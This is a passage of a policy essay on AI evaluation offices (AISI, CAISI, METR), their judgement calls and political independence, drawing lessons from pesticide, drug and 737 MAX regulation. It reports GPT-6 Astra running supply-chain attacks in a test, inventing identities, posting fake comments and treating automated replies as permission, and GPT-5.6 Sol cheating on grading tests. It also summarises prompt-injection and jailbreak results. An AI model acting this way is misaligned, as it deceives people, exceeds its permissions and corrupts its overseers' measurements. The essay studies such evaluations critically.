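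That conclusion may be right. If a scientist compares 20 types of tumour in each of 12 studies, and counts a result as significant if it had a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 12 of the 240 comparisons will look significant even if the chemical is harmless. When another critic, Christopher Portier, reanalysed the animal data, EFSA (2017) replied that assessors must also judge whether a statistically significant result matters biologically. But the German agency apparently missed the increases until another organisation disagreed with it. An evaluator who receives raw data should analyse them before reading the company's interpretation.

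Giving both agencies the same files would not have resolved all their differences, because they also disagreed about published studies of people exposed to glyphosate. IARC saw limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, although the only study then available that had followed people over time found no clear link. IARC also considered commercial weedkillers with other ingredients, while EFSA's conclusion was about glyphosate itself. Paskalev (2020) argues that the agencies' legal settings shaped their scientific assessments.

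In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition asking the European Union to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU continued to accept company-funded studies, but it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) to make them harder to hide. The rules have applied since 27 March 2021, according to EFSA's *Transparency Regulation and stakeholder engagement*.

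A company must now notify EFSA of each study it commissions to support an application, and so must the laboratory. EFSA can then compare the application with the notified studies. If one is missing and the company has no good explanation, EFSA can treat the application as invalid, which delays approval. EFSA must also publish the studies, apart from a limited set of trade secrets and personal details, and ask outsiders whether they know of other relevant evidence. In a serious controversy, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study itself.

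Axel Mie and Christina Rudén showed why such a list is useful in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (2023). They compared American and European regulatory files and found that European authorities had not received 9 of 35 studies, submitted by companies to the American regulator, of how pesticides affect the developing brain. AISI and its American counterpart could make the same comparison if they were free to tell each other what developers had sent them. The EU's new list might still miss a study that a company commissioned only for the American market.

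Nobody appears to have measured whether the reform has made EFSA's findings more accurate or more trusted. EFSA (2026) reports that an external evaluation strengthened its commitment to transparency, but this is EFSA's own assessment of itself. A fair test would be difficult because the rules changed for every applicant at once, so there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

Publishing studies has not ended the dispute over glyphosate either. In 2023, the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years. EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency met researchers from the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna in December 2025 to discuss the methods and findings of a new glyphosate study.

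### Boeing and the certification of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Congress lets the FAA delegate some of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly, and the two crashes that followed killed 346 people.

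The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that Boeing had concealed crucial information from its customers, pilots and the FAA, and that the authorized representatives had inherent conflicts of interest. According to Good Morning America, the committee also found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which helped it avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing had a lot of money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

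The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, an outcome he considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing should have shared the result, but some of the authorized representatives knew about the session and didn't tell the FAA.

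Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during certification, after its early safety analysis. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. AI evaluators face a similar danger when a developer keeps training a model they have already tested.

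The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe, and people died", Good Morning America reported. By contrast, a committee of outside experts recommended improvements but opposed dismantling delegation, which it considered effective and important to aviation's safety record, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

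Both views have merit. Flying was very safe under delegation, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to do all the checking itself. But a good average record is weak evidence about how delegation works when a manufacturer has an unusually strong reason to make a new system look minor. Ending delegation might not have prevented the crashes, because the FAA's own engineers would still have needed to know about the simulator session. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

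Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The next month Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, made the FAA approve individual representatives and introduced penalties for interfering with their work. An expert panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives.

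### What carries over to AI evaluation

How well these remedies would work for AI depends on whether evaluators have a stable standard and can repeat a measurement, and on whether the company can refuse.

| Field | Is there a stable standard? | Can someone repeat the measurement? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Yes, a legal limit for each pollutant | Yes, within days or weeks | Not legally, but about 30% of factories filed no report |
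| Drug trials | Partly, since success depends on the comparison | The analysis, yes; a new trial may take years | Not if it wants to sell the drug |
| Glyphosate | Mostly, though experts interpret the results differently | Rarely, since a rat cancer study takes about two years | Not if it wants to sell the chemical |
| 737 MAX | Yes, but it rested on a poor assumption about pilots | Yes, in a simulator, if the regulator knows what to try | Not if it wants to sell the aircraft |
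| AISI's tests | No, the tests change as models improve | Yes, cheaply, while the developer allows access | Yes |

Measurements should be easier to repeat for AI than for drugs or pesticides. A run of AISI's Zero Energy test can take less than a day, so a second evaluator could repeat the test within a week if the developer gave them access.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Two competent engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar results, so a large gap suggests that one made a mistake or lied. But competent AI evaluators may disagree only because one put more effort into elicitation. Paying them to agree with each other might encourage both to stop early.

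Random assignment doesn't carry over well to AI either, because only a handful of organisations can test a leading model for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year of the experiment. Developers still have some choice among these organisations, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

A list of studies like the EU's could be useful for AI even without a fixed standard, since a developer can say which tests it plans to run before anyone agrees on which scores are dangerous. But EFSA can delay an application if a study is missing, while AISI could only complain in public, which would risk its access to the next model.

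A law giving AISI the power to demand documents would help, but the 737 MAX case shows the limits of such a power. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft until Boeing handed over the results of the 2012 simulator session, but its officials did not ask for them because they did not know the session had taken place.

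## Judgements that remain inside a neutral evaluation

The FAA lacked evidence about MCAS, but even an office with complete evidence has to make choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as which danger to look for and how to count a doubtful result. AISI made several of these choices when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026.

### One test of GPT-6 Astra

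AISI first chose which risk to test. In July, agents in one of its cyber tests had attacked real software projects, so its staff built a simulation to see whether Astra would do the same. They gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise, an internet connection that someone seemed to have left on by accident, and signs that earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. The staff watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people's programs rely on.

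Astra carried out a full attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews.

A minister who read only AISI's result would think Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion from another test. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged seriously bad behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, and the company called Astra "better aligned". Both results may be right, because everyday coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while AISI designed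 its test to tempt the model. A reader should give more weight to OpenAI's test if they are worried about average behaviour, and to AISI's if they are worried about rare disasters.

The choice of comparison models also affects how a result looks. AISI compared Astra with two older OpenAI models. Astra might have looked restrained next to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which repeated its July attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns. However, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through an attack, so the 83% isn't directly comparable with Astra's figure.

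The wording of the instructions mattered even more. OpenAI's system card reports that in AISI's test, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI changed them to forbid internet access more explicitly. People often write vague rules, so testing with them is realistic, but strict rules are a better test of whether a model will knowingly disobey. It is unclear why AISI's later figure of 29.2% is so much higher than 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

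AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI built to block this kind of activity. The July test had used the same approach, with an open internet connection as well, and the software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in those conditions attacked real targets. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* points out that nobody could buy the two models responsible in the configurations AISI used. Results from an unfiltered model are still useful, because filters can fail and anyone who stole the model could run it without them.

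AISI had to decide what counted as an unsanctioned attack. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A more lenient evaluator might have counted some of Astra's attacks as authorised.

No test result can determine what rate of attacks is acceptable. If customers run a model millions of times, even GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% could be intolerable. AISI also had to choose how to word its conclusion. It wrote that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, and that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was fake. "Possible" is fair, but it would be equally fair if the chance were 1% or 60%. The same is true of "cannot rule out", which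 evaluators and developers also like to use.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a private nonprofit with no government role, but in June 2026 it published an unusually clear example of how much one such choice can matter. It was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person.

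The model cheated repeatedly. In some tasks it exploited its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
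| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in all three. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A handful of attempts can therefore change the estimate a lot, which partly explains the gap.

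The best way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who wants working software gets nothing useful from a model that has looked up the answers, so she should count cheating as failure. A bank worried about hackers might prefer to count it as success, because breaking into the marking system is a kind of hacking and criminals don't follow rules. Counting cheating as failure could also underestimate the model, which might have been able to finish some of those tasks honestly.

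Evaluators disagree on what counts as cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. By AISI's definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests, and every other model that AISI tested also attempted it at least sometimes. Comparing that rate with METR's requires first checking how each organisation applied its definition.

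Although METR considered none of its three figures robust, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible approach when a measurement fails, but it makes the conclusion depend on METR's judgement and partly on the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the text, as with METR's GPT-5 report. METR says that, by informal agreement, the company checked only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information.

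### How hard to test

An office must also decide when to stop testing. AISI's February 2026 estimate of how fast models' cyber abilities were growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In AISI's Zero Energy test in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. The model's fastest run cost about $50, which suggests roughly 22 million tokens if the price per token was the same. Under the earlier limit, the model would almost certainly have failed every time, and AISI might have reported that its hardest network was still secure.

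AISI knows about this problem. In *More compute, more capability*, it reports that raising the limit changes both how capable models seem and how fast they seem to be improving. In its 2024 paper on early lessons, AISI wrote that it aims to put more effort into elicitation where the risk is greater, for example when it is worried about well-funded attackers. This is a good policy, but it means AISI's judgement of how bad an attack would be affects how capable it finds the model.

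AISI's testing tiers have a similar effect, because a worrying result in the quick tests leads to more testing, while staff may stop after a reassuring one. AISI is therefore more likely to correct a false alarm than a missed danger, unless it also rechecks some reassuring results.

### The argument from inductive risk

"Inductive risk" is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.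 Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists also risk error much earlier, when they choose methods and classify their data. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who leans towards calling them tumours makes officials more likely to restrict a harmless dose and less likely to allow a harmful one.

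METR's staff had the same problem when they decided which attempts involved cheating and how to count them. A rule against recommending policies would not have helped, because these decisions come before any policy. In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not themselves evidence for a claim.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how values can change a summary. Suppose an office assigns probability *p* to a model being dangerous and must decide whether to open its report with a warning. If the model is harmless, a warning causes a loss of *F*, because companies waste money on precautions and delay useful products. If the model is dangerous and the office gives no warning, the resulting harm is *M*. Assume for now that a warning would prevent all of this harm.

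The expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of not warning is *pM*. Warning is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The table gives the results for a 30% chance of danger and a false alarm that costs £10 million.

| | Missed danger costs £10 million | Missed danger costs £90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which to warn | 50% | 10% |
| Expected cost of warning | £7 million | £7 million |
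| Expected cost of not warning | £3 million | £27 million |
| Cheaper choice | Don't warn | Warn |

Two offices could therefore agree on all the evidence and still write opposite summaries. The decision to warn also depends on the assumption that a warning prevents all the harm. If companies act on only half of what they hear, so that a warning prevents only half of the £90 million, the office should warn when the probability is above 18%. It should still warn at 30%, but no longer at 15%.

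AISI's staff have no special authority to decide how bad a false alarm or a missed danger would be. Ministers could tell them roughly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed danger. That would fit the rule against policy recommendations, but it would also let a minister who dislikes warnings raise the standard of proof. AISI should publish any such instruction, so that readers can see why a 30% chance of disaster, for example, did not appear in the summary.

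### Can the office leave the judgement to its readers?

Richard Jeffrey thought scientists could avoid the problem. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that their job is to assign probabilities to claims, and that they need not accept or reject them. People use the same claim for many different decisions, and evidence that is enough for one may be too little for another. He concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let each person apply it to their own problem.

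This is good advice for an evaluation office. If it reports a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, a hospital can take precautions while a small design company ignores it. The office could also work out the break-even point for them. At 30%, a warning is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7 divided by 0.3).

But the office still has to estimate the probability. It can count how often Astra attacks in a simulation, but not in the real world, and METR's three scoring rules would give three different probabilities. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a claim about what the probability is. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That may be true of a scientist thinking alone, but several people at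 an office have to agree on the number before the office publishes it.

Readers may also misunderstand probabilities, especially if the office expresses them in words. The climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found in 2009 that many readers took it to mean considerably less, and that printing the numbers next to the words helped. AISI could easily print the numbers too, but they won't help people who read about the evaluation in a ministerial press release that omits them.

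In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), Gregor Betz proposed another solution. Scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, by giving a wide range, stating their assumptions, or saying only that something is possible. The chance of error is then so small that they need not weigh the consequences of being wrong.

Hedging works well for describing a test. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. They find that a high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, weaker evidence that it can answer specialist questions in other sciences, and very little evidence of general reasoning. A developer who makes only the narrowest claim gives critics little to dispute.

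AISI was similarly careful about Zero Energy, concluding that the two Astra models could break into "a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". But calling the network "hardened" still required judgement, and someone could reasonably dispute how hardened it was. Help Net Security notes that the network's builders had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

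Betz's approach is less helpful for choosing what to emphasise. AISI stressed that its results showed the models' minimum abilities and that their true abilities were probably greater, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC stressed that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both hedges are correct, but a summary that opens with AISI's will worry people more than one that opens with Haigh's. Engadget also chose what to emphasise when its headline gave the time of the fastest of 12 runs, "five hours", rather than the median of about 15 hours.

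Betz therefore seems right about individual statements but not about summaries, because an office could hedge every sentence correctly and still mislead a minister who reads only the first page.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

The US centre, then called CAISI, faced the same choices under more political pressure when it published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI ran them on its own computers without needing the company's permission.

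The American models did better on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

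Other researchers can check these measurements by downloading the models. Later work also supports the general conclusion about ability. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and AISI reports that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. AISI had also tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on short cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. Both types of test put GLM-5.2 behind, but the size of the gap depends on which one evaluators choose.

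CAISI's cost comparison depended much more on which models it chose. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which is useful to a customer choosing between those two. But the study also included Claude Opus 4, whose list price per token was many times higher than DeepSeek's. Someone who wanted to make American AI look expensive could have used Opus 4 for the comparison instead.

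CAISI's most political measure was how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The Trump administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to look for the party's talking points. CAISI did not test whether the models also repeated misleading claims by the American government, so its results can't show which country's models are more politically biased overall.

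CAISI had a reasonable defence. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so it had a specific reason to expect this bias in Chinese models. A business that wants to use DeepSeek to summarise news about Taiwan would want to know about it. The test was worth doing, but a neutral office would also have looked for bias in American models, or at least explained why it had not.

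Critics objected most strongly to the presentation. The AI developer Eric Hartford argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report was a political attack and offered no evidence of backdoors or of the models sending data to China. CAISI had not claimed to find any, so the objection does not affect its measurements. It applies more strongly to the announcement, which could easily have led readers to think that CAISI had caught DeepSeek spying. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates".

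AISI framed the same kind of result differently in its findings on GLM-5.2. It reported that open models such as GLM-5.2 were behind, but also that the gap, which was between 6 and 10 months in 2025, had narrowed. Lutnick could have used that result to boast about America's lead, and a Chinese official to boast about how fast China was catching up.

British officials also presented results favourably. When AISI's testers took longer to get around a newer model's safety rules than an older model's, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology called the increase "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is accurate, but an expert could still get past the newer model's rules within a day.

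If critics doubt that DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests, someone can run the test again. Repeating the test won't settle whether the announcement was fair, and disliking Lutnick's conclusion is not a reason to doubt the 94% figure.

### What an office can do about its own judgements

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, David Manheim warns against both trusting evaluations blindly and ignoring them because they are imperfect. An office can help readers avoid both mistakes by showing how much its judgements matter.

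A government evaluator can start by publishing its thresholds before it tests a model. Otherwise, staff who see an awkward score may be tempted to move the threshold, perhaps without realising it. AISI has wanted to do this since 2024, but thresholds are difficult to set, as OpenAI admitted about one of its biology tests. The test asks a model to predict how mutations affect a human protein. OpenAI used a score of 0.60 as a provisional sign of Critical ability, based on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. If OpenAI had chosen 0.35, the same score would have been a warning sign. Publishing a threshold in advance doesn't make it correct, but it lets other experts object before anyone knows which model will cross it.

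An office should also publish its predictions. Engadget reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. Readers who know this have good reason to take the result more seriously, because it surprised the people who built the test. They also know that AISI's next prediction might be too cautious.

When a choice changes the result a lot, the office can report the result both ways, as METR did. Journalists seem able to report such results clearly. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the dependence on scoring in its headline and gave both the lowest and highest figures. For Astra, AISI could print the attack rates under vague and strict instructions side by side, with the safeguards on and off. The office can't do this for every choice, since ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions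 of the result. It should pick the few that could change a reader's decision and report those both ways in the summary, for people who don't read the technical report.

Finally, an office can publish disagreements among its own staff. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a classified report that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate, and the report included the bureau's reasons. The public version published that month left out the bureau's disagreement. Inspectors later found that Iraq had not restarted the programme. If one of AISI's testers thinks that Astra attacked only because it had recognised that it was in a simulation, a paragraph giving her reasons would be more useful to a minister than the word "possible".

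## Who controls the office's leadership, money and publications

An office can publish its thresholds, predictions and internal disagreements only with permission. A politician who dislikes its findings can influence the office without changing any test results.

A minister tired of alarming reports about new models could replace the office's director with someone who sincerely thinks other risks matter more and will test for those instead. He could also cut the office's budget. A dozen attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra at AISI's Zero Energy test would cost about $2,000 in computing time at the median price, so a cut would fall mainly on the specialists who spend weeks probing a model by hand. Or he could change who the staff report to. If the official in charge of attracting AI investment hears every result first, the staff will soon learn which results are unwelcome.

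An official could also decide which reports come out. If the office finds serious problems in three of ten models and the official holds back two of those reports, the public sees serious problems in one of eight models, or 12.5% instead of 30%, even though every published report is accurate.

Developers can also influence the office through its staff. A tester may own shares in the company whose model she is judging, have friends there, or hope to work there next. These ties can affect which doubtful results she decides to check again, even if nobody threatens her.

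### The American centre from April to August 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the job for four days. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with the company, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

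Having worked at a leading developer did not disqualify everyone from senior roles at CAISI. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A director's ties to a company whose models he will judge are a reasonable concern, and the administration may have wanted a stricter standard for that post, but it does not appear to have published one.

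Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had trained as a neuroscientist and run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* quotes the Commerce Department as saying he brought "the scientific leadership needed" to evaluate frontier models.

In May, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal's sources said that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while the White House finished an executive order on AI. President Trump signed the order in June. About a week later, the Journal reported that several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and share results inside the government.

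White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together". She praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In the remarks the Journal quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Security is a plausible reason for such an order, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. However, CAISI could have left out the dangerous details and still published its overall findings, as AISI does. Despite the order, the public did learn the result of the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, which AISI reported that July.

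A complete halt in publishing is less misleading than the selective one in the example above, because readers at least know that something is missing. But it still leaves them with much less information. While CAISI published nothing, Americans who wanted a government's assessment of an American model had to read one from the British government.

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason and no date for a permanent successor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who directs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

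The main events up to this point are not in serious doubt, because anyone could see that the announcement was gone and that no new reports were appearing. Accounts of who gave the orders, and why, are less certain because they come from the newspapers' unnamed sources. The Journal reported that some officials resented Cairncross's growing role in evaluation, so a few of its sources may have had a motive to present him as responsible.

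### A new name and an informal line to the White House

CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, when it adopted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, with the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. None of the four worked at CAISSI. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

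Eight days later, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the administration's account, which also came from unnamed officials. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the government makes its AI decisions. A Commerce official said that, six months earlier, Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. If that is right, the White House had been involved since about the time of Burns's removal, and Lutnick had agreed to it.

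The Associated Press reported a somewhat different arrangement on 8 November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at CAISSI. They said that the White House line was informal and that CAISSI's staff had only recently been asked to follow it. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, so it is unclear whether the three officials ever moved.

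An informal line makes it harder to find out who decided to hold back a report. Congress can question Raman, but he may not have made the decision. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry, though nobody has produced evidence that they have. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is possible, since a small office several levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to overlook. But by November its regular budget was still $10 million and it had no permanent director.

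Later that month Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports. An unnamed source said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. It isn't clear whether CAISSI's staff now answer to Davies. Cairncross's office had also asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI that September, so it had tried to control when both the American and the British evaluators could do their work.

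The administration says it wants independent checks. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC in October that the government was not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies to report that they had tested their own models.

MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* adds that he suggested using outside auditors, who would report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. He did not say what role CAISSI would have.

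### AISI in the Cabinet Office

AISI also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but the government announced the move. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, he abolished AISI's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the responsibilities the Cabinet Office would take over. The same document makes the Cabinet Office responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, and sets up an AI Taskforce beside the Prime Minister to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. AISI therefore still shares a department with people whose work would be easier if AISI's findings were reassuring.

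The move also risked driving staff away. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. British civil service law requires officials to be impartial and departments to recruit them on merit, which gives individual staff some security. But no statute sets out AISI's duties, guarantees its budget or gives it a right to publish. The law that created the US Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, gives its director a four-year term. An earlier British government promised to put AISI "on a statutory footing", according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still described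 the institute as having no statutory power, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

For now, AISI's usefulness to ministers is mostly what protects it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) used AISI's measurements to tell Parliament how quickly AI's cyber abilities were growing, and promised that AISI would supply evidence for new security rules. He described its purpose as grounding government policy in "independent evidence". He also had to tell Parliament about AISI's own July incident, but stressed that ordinary security measures would almost certainly have prevented it and the similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

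AISI's usefulness to ministers protects it less than a law would. Ministers who quote AISI in support of their policies have reason to keep it running, but also to be disappointed if its next result undercuts those policies. There is no public evidence that British ministers have blocked an AISI report, but a future minister who wanted to block one would face few legal obstacles.

Some of AISI's senior people have also advised the government directly. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She left those full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She therefore still has roles in both the institute that supplies findings and the group that drives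 strategy. This helps the Taskforce understand what the tests mean, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish AISI's evidence from the government's strategy.

On 13 October, AISI gave evidence to a Commons inquiry on the same panel as senior government officials. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had appeared on a separate panel and answered questions about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Grouping AISI with officials made sense because it is part of the government, but an MP who wanted a candid account of how ministers use its findings might have preferred to question it alone.

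### How much the two offices get

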